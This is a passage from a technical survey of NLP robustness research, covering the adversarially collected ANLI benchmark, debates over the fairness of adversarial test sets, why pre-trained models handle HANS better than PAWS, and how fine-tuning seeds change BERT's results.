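3. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Once the model was wrong, the worker explained what might have misled it.
4. Two other people checked the label of each pair that fooled the model. If they disagreed, a third person decided.
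5. The researchers trained a new model on all the data so far, and the next round began with new passages.

One passage in the second round defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker asked to contradict the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," but the model predicted entailment. Of the three people who checked the example, two chose contradiction and one chose neutral. Nearly all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the passage, so the model may have relied on word overlap, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

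| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Larger BERT | Group of RoBERTa models | Group of RoBERTa models |
| Opponent's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions and others |
| Verified errors (% of all pairs written) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
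| Average tries per verified error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The researchers converted FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence, to NLI. In the last two rounds, the system picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single training run.

The models became harder to fool. The small rise in how often people fooled them in the third round came from the new kinds of passage, since the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%.

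The test sets contain only verified model errors. The training sets also include unchecked attempts that failed to fool the model. Judging by the error rates, only about 10,000 of the 162,865 training pairs are verified errors.

### What retraining changed

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on progressively more data and tested it on all three rounds. Guessing would score about 33% on each.

| RoBERTa's training data (accuracy, %) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds | SNLI | MNLI |
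|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| Plus FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 35.8 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| Plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 43.7 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| Plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Accuracy across all rounds rose from 31.1% to 53.7%, and the SNLI and MNLI scores hardly changed. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy on the round 3 development set still rose from 31.1% to 40.5% when the researchers replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with an equal number of ANLI pairs.

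Adding the first round's data raised accuracy on that round by almost 15 points but left accuracy on round 3 at 22%. This is largely because the round 3 test includes only pairs that had fooled a RoBERTa model already trained on rounds 1 and 2. If the earlier data had taught those models to handle some kind of inference reliably, few pairs of that kind could have entered the test.

The round 3 writers were not trying to fool BERT, so its results provide a partial check. Adding examples from the first two rounds to its training data raised its round 3 accuracy from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is still no better than guessing.

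Much of the improvement on rounds 2 and 3 could come from models learning a new set of writing habits. A RoBERTa model that had all the training data but read only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8% on those rounds, while the model that also read the passages scored 48.9% and 44.4%, only about two points higher. Hypothesis-only models trained on SNLI and MNLI did no better than chance, so the useful clues probably came from ANLI's own training pairs.

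Nie and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the tests are very hard. They also have evidence that the training data is sound, since RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. Both explanations could be partly right.

In tests from other researchers, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on a set of numerical reasoning problems from 62.1% to 80.6%, after tuning on that set's development data. Accuracy on a similar test of misleading word overlap barely changed, going from 67.9% to 67.4%.

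### What fooled the models

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined what each pair required of a reader. A linguistics expert spent several hundred hours labeling all 3,200 development pairs, and each pair could receive several labels. A second expert labeled 200 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about the broad categories.

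| Share of development pairs (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge or plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Changes of word order, implications and wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
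| Wrong label, in the expert's view | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Writers who could choose their own method mostly relied on information the passage did not state. Less than 30% of the pairs fall into the category that includes the kind of reordering HANS tests, and such reordering is only part of that category.

The share of pairs involving numbers halved by the third round. Williams and colleagues suggest that training on earlier rounds may have caused the small drop in round 2 by fixing this weakness. Their figures for each type of passage indicate that the larger drop in round 3 happened because the sources other than Wikipedia contain fewer numbers. Across all three rounds, 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs involve numbers, which implies a share of about 40% for the 200 Wikipedia pairs in round 3. Only 3.5% of the fiction pairs involve numbers. The outside test showed that RoBERTa did get better at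 numerical problems, but writers could still find numerical examples that fooled it.

Reference was the hardest category for the models overall. The RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 41% on these pairs and 52% on pairs involving numbers.

Wrong labels are too rare to explain the low scores, although a few labels have gone out of date. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis states that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The official label, entailment, was right when the worker wrote the hypothesis in 2019, but by 2026 the films were 48 and 22 years old.

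### Whether adversarial examples make better training data

ANLI can't show whether asking people to fool a model improves the data, because it differs from SNLI and MNLI in other ways, such as its longer passages. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomized experiment to isolate the effect. The task was to answer a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage.

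The researchers assigned 741 question writers at random to one of three groups. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, either BERT or a similar model called ELECTRA. The third group wrote questions without a model. All three worked from the same pool of passages.

For each opponent, the researchers built three training sets of equal size: one of only questions that had fooled the model, one of a random sample of questions written to fool it, and one of ordinary questions. The table shows results for RoBERTa trained on the sets that used BERT as the opponent. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly.

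| RoBERTa's exact-match accuracy (%) | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a sample of all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually hurt them on other tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. Adding the original 23,100 training questions to each training set narrowed the differences.

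The random sample of attempts usually worked better than the questions that had fooled the model. Writers trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about people and dates than writers of ordinary questions did, probably because BERT answered those well. Keeping only the successful attempts seems to have skewed the data further.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round was too short a trial. They ran 20 rounds of NLI data collection on ten paragraphs, with 550 new hypotheses in each round. One group of writers had no model to fool, one faced the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one faced a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Eight researchers wrote a separate test set of about 1,000 examples on the same paragraphs without using a model.

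Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, after which progress slowed. By the end, the model trained on data from the third group reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that the adversarial examples were still better value.

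Part of this advantage was specific to RoBERTa. ALBERT, a related model that no writer had tried to fool, scored 85.8% when trained on the adversarial data and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. On HANS and the mismatched part of MNLI, the models from all three groups performed about as well as the model they started from. Training on the adversarial data didn't improve HANS scores, even though that data contained fewer entailments with high word overlap. Neither study shows that adversarial collection improves accuracy on other kinds of text.

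More rounds may not always help, either. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes an idealized version of the process, in which each new model has an error rate of at most ε on its training mixture and writers can find all its remaining mistakes. If the starting data resembles the target, a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate of order ε². With ε at 10%, that would be 1% times some constant. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the models are wrong, and training each model on its predecessors' mistakes makes that rare.

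Shirali and colleagues prove that further improvement isn't guaranteed after three rounds. On some problems, later models get wrong what earlier ones got right, so more rounds bring no further progress. This is a worst case and doesn't rule out the longer improvement that Wallace and colleagues saw.

Also, when an example has the wrong label, a correct answer counts as a model error. As models improve, these cases make up a growing share of the apparent errors, which is why ANLI needed people to check the labels.

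### Whether the test is fair

BERT scored zero on the first ANLI test because the test contains only pairs that this BERT model got wrong. A score far below chance on ANLI may therefore show only that people wrote the examples to fool that model or a similar one, whereas on HANS such a score suggests that the model follows a misleading rule.

A test built from one model's mistakes can make that model look worse than an equally good one. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and share 40 mistakes. A test made from the first model's 100 mistakes would give it 0% and the other model 60%. Something similar happened in ANLI. After training on the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4% on round 3 and RoBERTa scored 20.4%, although RoBERTa was clearly better on SNLI, MNLI and the first round.

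ANLI is hard for models in general and especially hard for RoBERTa, the model that people were trying to fool when they wrote rounds 2 and 3. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models trained on SNLI and MNLI. On those two rounds, most models performed at chance, and the larger RoBERTa was well below it. Only the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, did better than chance.

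They also studied a cheaper method, which removes items from an existing test if simple classifiers can usually answer them from one model's internal representations. They repeated this with 18 models. The strongest filter cut every model's MNLI accuracy to 45% or less. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model ranked lower when the filter used that same pre-trained model. Stronger filters also left a higher proportion of items on which human annotators had disagreed.

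In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that choosing examples because a model fails on them is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good test. Such a test can leave out skills that model has already mastered, so it can't show whether a new model lacks them. It also rewards researchers for building models that make different mistakes rather than fewer. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary tests by widening their coverage, making their labels more reliable and including enough examples to detect small differences.

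Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, defend the adversarial approach. Several of them had worked on ANLI, and Dynabench is their platform for collecting more adversarial data. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems in critical uses. To keep models from losing skills they already have, they recommend testing on every earlier round and on good ordinary tests.

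Kiela and colleagues also propose using several kinds of model as opponents, and they began a fourth round of ANLI with two. This makes a test less dependent on one model's weaknesses, but they accept that it can't guarantee that the test will be fair to future models. They put the cost of an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for a checked SNLI example and $0.64 for MNLI, and argue that a harder test may stay useful for longer. In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI when prompted with a few examples.

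The two sides agree on one alternative, measuring how hard each model is for people to fool. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions of this kind, and Dynabench reports the share of human-written examples that are verified errors. This comparison is fairer than a fixed test built from one model's mistakes because every model faces writers trying to fool it specifically. But it requires writers of similar skill and passages of similar difficulty, and the ANLI error rates show how much the passages matter.

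According to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026), recent benchmarks still drop candidate questions that enough models in a panel answer correctly, and scoring the same models on the remaining questions is a form of circular analysis. The paper cites an experiment in which two families of models, descended from Llama and Qwen, were nearly tied on two benchmarks. Selecting questions by two of the questions' features could put either family ahead by six to eleven points.

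## Why does pre-training help on some tests and not on others?

To measure what pre-training adds, Tu and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa with a copy of the smaller BERT that started from random weights and learned only from the labeled examples. Each model trained for up to 20 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. The researchers kept the version of each model with the best in-distribution accuracy and averaged results over five runs.

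| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, no pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| Larger BERT | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the model without pre-training scored what the shortcut alone would give, and the larger RoBERTa scored 27 points higher. On PAWS-QQP, three of the four pre-trained models did worse than the one without pre-training, and the fourth beat it by only two points.

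This doesn't show that pre-training made BERT worse at recognizing paraphrases, because the model without pre-training may have answered "not a paraphrase" more often. But pre-training clearly did much less for accuracy on PAWS-QQP than on HANS, although both tests target word overlap.

### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue that pre-trained models do better on HANS because they can learn from rare examples in their fine-tuning data, which models without pre-training mostly fail to do. They argue that the HANS patterns do appear in that data, so the improvement need not come from varied pre-training text helping models handle patterns missing from it. In MNLI, they found 727 pairs where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the right answer is not entailment. In QQP, they found 247 pairs of questions that contain exactly the same words but are not paraphrases.

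A model gains almost no training accuracy by learning these pairs. The 727 pairs in MNLI are 0.19% of its 392,702 training pairs, so a model that got only those wrong would still have 99.81% training accuracy. The 247 pairs in QQP are about 0.07% of its training set.

Other researchers found even fewer such pairs in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic and 2,158 that support it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted 241 and 2,139. All three counts use the same basic criterion, that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, so Tu and colleagues' higher figure may come from details such as how their program treated punctuation, capital letters and repeated words. By the two lower counts, the heuristic gives the right answer for about nine in ten pairs with complete overlap.

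Even the 261 pairs may be weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction. Only the other 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 training examples, would push it toward using grammar. One of these has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

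The HANS results by category loosely fit the explanation. Tu and colleagues report that 85% of their 727 counterexample pairs belong to the lexical overlap category. The smaller BERT scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on constituent and 52.7% on subsequence, so it did best where the training data had the most counterexamples. But switching to the smaller RoBERTa raised all three scores by 11 to 13 points. If only the number of counterexamples mattered, the lexical overlap score should have risen far more than the others.

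### Removing the counterexamples

If pre-trained models learn from minority examples, they should do worse on HANS when those examples are removed from the fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailment pairs in MNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They removed increasing numbers of the highest-overlap pairs and fine-tuned the models on the rest. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of pairs at random.

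Removing training pairs at random left HANS accuracy unchanged, while removing high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. After 6.4% of the training data was removed this way, most of the pre-trained models had accuracy close to 50%, no better than a model without pre-training. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better than the rest.

The experiment shows that success on HANS depends on high-overlap non-entailments in the training data, but not that a few hundred of them are enough. When the researchers had removed 6.4% of the training data, they had taken out about 25,000 pairs, almost a tenth of all the non-entailments in MNLI. That is about 35 times the 727 non-entailments with complete overlap, so most of the removed pairs must have had only partial overlap. Removing them left fewer counterexamples to the overlap shortcut. It also made overlap a better predictor of entailment, which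 strengthened the training signal for the shortcut.

A second experiment better isolated the effect of the rare pairs. When Tu and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on QQP together with several other datasets, it scored 45.9% on PAWS-QQP. The score fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 non-paraphrases with complete word overlap from QQP, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. The non-paraphrases with complete overlap make up about 0.06% of QQP, so a very small number of examples can evidently change how BERT treats word overlap.

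Zhang and Pavlick's results suggest that much larger models also need counterexamples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many weights as the larger BERT, on MNLI. They then trained it on up to 73,080 artificial pairs in which every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS fell toward zero.

Artificial pairs not selected this way produced no such consistent collapse. About 8% of the complete-overlap pairs in that data were non-entailments, close to the 10% in MNLI. The two kinds of artificial data also differ in how common complete overlap is, since it is rare among ordinary entailments but present in all the selected ones. The collapse therefore shows what happens when a shortcut works on every example in the new data, but not how many exceptions would have prevented it.

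### Why PAWS takes more examples

QQP contains some counterexamples, so if pre-trained models can learn from rare ones, they should improve on PAWS-QQP as well. Tu and colleagues suggest that the PAWS pattern takes more examples to learn. To test this, they trained models directly on the challenge sets, using 11,990 pairs each from PAWS-QQP and HANS, and tracked accuracy as the training data grew.

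All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS-QQP, accuracy rose slowly, and the models had difficulty reaching about 90% even with the full training set. This suggests that a few hundred counterexamples in QQP are too few, particularly when the other 99.9% of the data mostly favors the shortcut.

Part of the difference comes from how the tests are made. HANS has only 30 templates, so a model trained on some of its pairs has already seen the structure of every test pair. Perfect accuracy could mean that the model learned the templates rather than the grammar behind them. PAWS comes from real questions, and its human raters sometimes disagreed about the labels, so 90% accuracy is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

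PAWS sentences are also longer and more complex than those in HANS. Their parse trees average 11.4 levels, against 7.5 in HANS. On PAWS-QQP, the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models were less accurate as sentence length and tree height increased. In one difficult pair, the first question is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the second swaps "poor" and "rich". To tell the questions apart, a model has to connect each adjective with the right half of the sentence. Length and complexity tend to rise together, though, so these results don't show which of them causes the difficulty.

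### What longer fine-tuning changes

BERT's accuracy on MNLI and QQP stopped improving after about three epochs, a common point to end fine-tuning, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth epoch.

Tu and colleagues traced the late improvement to the minority examples, which they defined more broadly for this analysis as non-entailments with at least 80% overlap. Training tries to reduce the *loss*, which is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability. On the minority examples, the loss fell more slowly than the average and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Accuracy on similar pairs in the development data leveled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for the development data as a whole.

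The delay may come from how training works. Tu and colleagues updated the smaller models after every batch of 32 examples, so only about one batch in 17 would contain any of the 727 pairs with complete overlap. Early on, the common examples produce most of the loss and determine most of the changes to the weights. Once the model handles those well, the rare examples account for more of the remaining loss. Someone who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off will therefore stop before the model has learned the exceptions.

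In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared models after one epoch and after six. They fine-tuned each model six times and reported the median. For the lexical overlap part of HANS, they reported how often each model answered "entailment" when the hypothesis followed from the premise and when it didn't.

| "Entailment" answers (%) | 1 epoch: follows | 1 epoch: does not follow | 6 epochs: follows | 6 epochs: does not follow |
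|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 97.3 | 96.4 | 62.0 | 56.5 |
| Larger BERT | 91.1 | 72.4 | 82.6 | 32.0 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 99.4 | 90.3 | 98.0 | 23.2 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 99.8 | 18.6 | 99.6 | 7.6 |

Between epochs one and six, the smaller RoBERTa learned to distinguish correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. It still accepted almost all the correct ones, but the share of incorrect ones it accepted fell from 90% to 23%.

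The smaller BERT, by contrast, largely stopped following the shortcut but learned little to replace it. After six epochs, it predicted "entailment" for 62% of the correct hypotheses and 57% of the incorrect ones. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut as the difference between a model's accuracy on the two labels, which dropped from 93.7 points to 18.5, but a model that answers at random would also score well on this measure. In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, where training could run to 20 epochs, the same size of BERT reached 75.8% on this part of HANS.

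The larger ELECTRA did best on PAWS-QQP, with 56.6% accuracy after six epochs, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8%. ELECTRA labeled 94% of the true paraphrases as paraphrases and also gave that label to 58% of the other pairs, a difference of 36 points. For the smaller BERT, the figures from Utama and colleagues imply a difference of about seven points. A stronger pre-trained model can therefore learn some of what PAWS tests, even when its overall accuracy is low.

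Abilities that models learn this late may also be fragile. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, took MNLI training pairs on which BERT had low confidence and inserted random letters into 30% of their content words. This reduced the overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a model that relied on overlap should have predicted "entailment" less often. Instead, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on the entailments and fell by 29 on the contradictions, which suggests that it was predicting "entailment" more often. One explanation Bhargava and colleagues offer is that the model learns to recognize non-entailment from scarce evidence, loses that ability first when the text is damaged, and then relies on the remaining overlap.

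### How much size matters

Bhargava and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT models of six sizes, along with RoBERTa and ALBERT. They ran each experiment with two training programs, their own and one from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source models. The MNLI figures here come from the Hugging Face program.

| Model | Weights (millions) | MNLI (%) | HANS, Hugging Face program (%) | HANS, own program (%) |
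|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
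| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

Going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium added 15 points on MNLI but almost nothing on HANS. HANS accuracy began to rise somewhere between 42 and 110 million weights. The four smallest models were also pre-trained, so pre-training alone isn't enough to produce the gain. The exact threshold may depend on how long the models were fine-tuned, which was at most four epochs with the researchers' own program.

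ALBERT does much better than you would expect from its number of weights. It uses the same weights in every layer, so it can have as many layers as a larger model with far fewer weights. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model will learn the exceptions.

In one case, the choice of training program mattered about as much as model size. BERT-base averaged 54% with one program and 69% with the other. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that different batch sizes contributed to the greater variation they saw with their own program. Scores also vary by chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that near-identical runs scored from 5% to 55% on one part of HANS. Small differences between models in this table therefore mean little, but the jump from the four smallest models to the rest appears with both programs.

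Models larger than these do better still, though the gains from size slow down. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports that the larger BERT, with ordinary fine-tuning, scored 73.8% on HANS and 42.9% on PAWS. T5-3B, a Google model with almost nine times as many weights, scored 78.9% and 51.2%.

Larger models could do better because they have more capacity during fine-tuning, or because pre-training has already made them better at learning unusual patterns. Bandel and colleagues looked for evidence of the second explanation in models that had not been fine-tuned. They ranked 3,000 sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured the *perplexity* of small and large models on the more and less probable sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among,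 so lower is better.

The larger BERT's perplexity was 4% lower than the smaller one's on probable sentences and 15% lower on improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%. This fits the idea that size mainly helps with rare material, but the smaller models' perplexity on probable sentences was already about 2.5, and perplexity can't go below 1, so there was less room for improvement. A sentence can also be improbable without being a counterexample to a shortcut. The experiment makes it plausible that the larger models' robustness comes from pre-training, but it doesn't show that being better at predicting improbable sentences helps on HANS.

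The effect of the amount of pre-training text is harder to assess, because RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training recipe. Tu and colleagues attribute the whole difference to more text, but the 12 points that the smaller RoBERTa gained over BERT on HANS could come from either change.

### Changes to the model that did not help

Bhargava and colleagues tried three changes to the model or its training to make it rely less on surface clues. None beat ordinary fine-tuning on HANS, although they ran some of these experiments only once.

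The first model was a *Siamese network*, which processes the premise and hypothesis separately and compares only a summary of each. The researchers hoped that a model unable to match individual words across the two sentences would have to learn something more abstract. It scored between 51% and 53% on HANS and also did worse on MNLI. The summaries may have lost the word-order details that HANS requires.

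*Adapters* are small components trained between the layers of a pre-trained model, whose own weights stay fixed. If ordinary fine-tuning damages a model's knowledge of grammar, adapters should preserve it. With adapters, RoBERTa-large scored about 90% on MNLI, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its HANS score fell from 80% to 76%. RoBERTa-base's HANS score fell from 73% to 57%. These results don't support the idea that fine-tuning fails on HANS because it erases grammatical knowledge. They fit better with the view of McCoy and colleagues that BERT has this knowledge but training on MNLI does little to make the model use it.

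The third method, HEX, trains a simple word-based model alongside BERT and tries to remove from BERT's representation whatever the simple model can capture. It scored 51% on HANS and only 56% on MNLI. Bhargava and colleagues repeat an earlier suggestion that BERT's final representation may mostly encode the predicted label, which would leave little for HEX to separate out.

Selecting the training data gave mixed results. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS when the researchers trained it on some easy pairs and then on a set of hard ones about a quarter the size of MNLI. When they added another 13% of the data, it no longer did well on HANS. They could not find such a subset for BERT-base. The drop on HANS fits the minority-example account, since extra pairs that favor the shortcut can outweigh the exceptions. The results also show how hard it is to find the right subset without testing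 on HANS itself.

### Ordinary changes in the text

Pre-training seems to help more reliably when the test data comes from a different source but isn't designed to defeat a shortcut. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied such realistic changes with seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. Pre-trained Transformers lost much less accuracy than older models, including word-counting models and networks that read text in sequence. More varied pre-training data could improve robustness further, but larger models were not necessarily more robust.

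That last finding does not contradict the HANS results, because the two tests measure different things. A shortcut often still works on text from a new source, as it does on the unfamiliar genres in MNLI. A model can therefore cope with new vocabulary and subject matter while relying on word overlap. It can do well on HANS only if it has learned when overlap is misleading, and larger models learn this better from a few examples.

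Pre-training doesn't help with every kind of change in the data. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found that pre-trained Transformers were less robust than older models when part of the data was noisy.

### Giving the rare examples more weight

Under the minority-example account, models already learn from the few counterexamples in their training data. Putting more emphasis on those examples during training should therefore improve performance on challenge sets, even if no new ones are added.

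*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* tested this by further training BERT on examples that a simpler model never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Using a word-counting model, it found 63,390 such examples in MNLI. After ordinary fine-tuning, three more epochs on these examples alone raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5%. The same number of random examples raised it only to 63.6%, so the choice of examples mattered more than the extra training. The same method raised PAWS-QQP accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%. Accuracy on MNLI and QQP fell by one or two points.

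Extra training on the 63,390 selected MNLI pairs could have produced the gain on HANS without improving the model's grasp of grammar. Entailments have more word overlap than other pairs in MNLI as a whole, but less among the selected pairs. The model may simply have learned to rely on overlap less, or even to treat it as a sign of non-entailment.

Korakakis and colleagues developed a gentler method that doesn't require a separate stage of training. They call an example a minority example if a small model, TinyBERT, gets it wrong. Whenever the main model processes a majority example, the method mixes in the representation of a random minority example with the same label:

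*z* = (1 − λ) · *f*(majority example) + λ · *f*(minority example),

where *f* is the list of numbers the model computes for an example, and λ is a random value between 0 and 0.5. The majority example always contributes at least half of the mixture. The model then learns to predict the shared label from *z*, which contains weaker traces of the shortcut than the majority example alone.

With the smaller BERT, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6% on HANS and from 33.8% to 56.9% on PAWS, while lowering it by less than half a point on MNLI and QQP. T5-3B also improved, from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. The average gain on a collection of ordinary out-of-distribution tests was only about three points, as expected if those tests depend less on the exceptions.

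These results support the claim that ordinary fine-tuning underuses useful evidence in the training data. They test the role of overlap counterexamples less directly, because TinyBERT can get a pair wrong for many other reasons, such as difficult vocabulary or an incorrect label.

Ravuru and Srivastava targeted particular shortcuts instead. During training, they combined BERT's predictions with those of a model given only the surface patterns they had identified. Where those patterns already gave the right answer, BERT had little left to learn, so the counterexamples had more influence on its weights. Accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, and MNLI accuracy fell by about one point. The standard deviation across the three runs was 19 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

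Most of these methods address only the mistake of predicting entailment because two sentences share many words. A model that relies on overlap may also reject entailments whose sentences share few words. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) tested BERT and RoBERTa on such pairs and found that three methods for reducing this reliance did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning.

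## Why do nearly identical training runs give such different results?

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data still involves chance, because the new output layer starts from random weights and the training examples come in random order. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times to measure the effect. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and made three passes through the data, so only the random seed differed.

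All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object.

### Which constructions varied

| HANS accuracy over 100 runs (%) | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: overlap | 93 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
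| Entailment: subsequence | 98 | 99 | 100 | under 1 |
| Entailment: constituent | 96 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Non-entailment: overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Non-entailment: subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Non-entailment: constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

Lexical overlap non-entailments were the only category in which accuracy varied widely overall. In four of its five constructions, accuracy ranged by more than 55 points across runs. The exception was passives, where no run got more than 4% right.

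The averages for the other categories leave out some variation. Among the constituent non-entailments, accuracy on clauses after words such as "unless" ranged from 14% to 70% across runs, while accuracy on two other constructions never exceeded 3%.

The original HANS experiment reported 0% accuracy on subject-object swaps, but that was the lowest score in a set of 100 runs that averaged 19%. With a different seed, a researcher could have reported 66% and concluded that BERT partly understands the difference between subject and object. The broader finding that BERT does poorly on non-entailment examples depends less on the seed, because even the best run got only 55% of the lexical overlap non-entailments right, and no run got more than 24% on either of the other two non-entailment groups.

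### Why the MNLI score stays still

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest an explanation based on the *loss surface*. Each point on this surface is a possible setting of the model's weights, and the point's height is the loss. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low point. MNLI has few examples that separate word overlap from grammar, so there may be many low points with nearly the same MNLI loss but different behavior on HANS. The seed then determines which one a run reaches.

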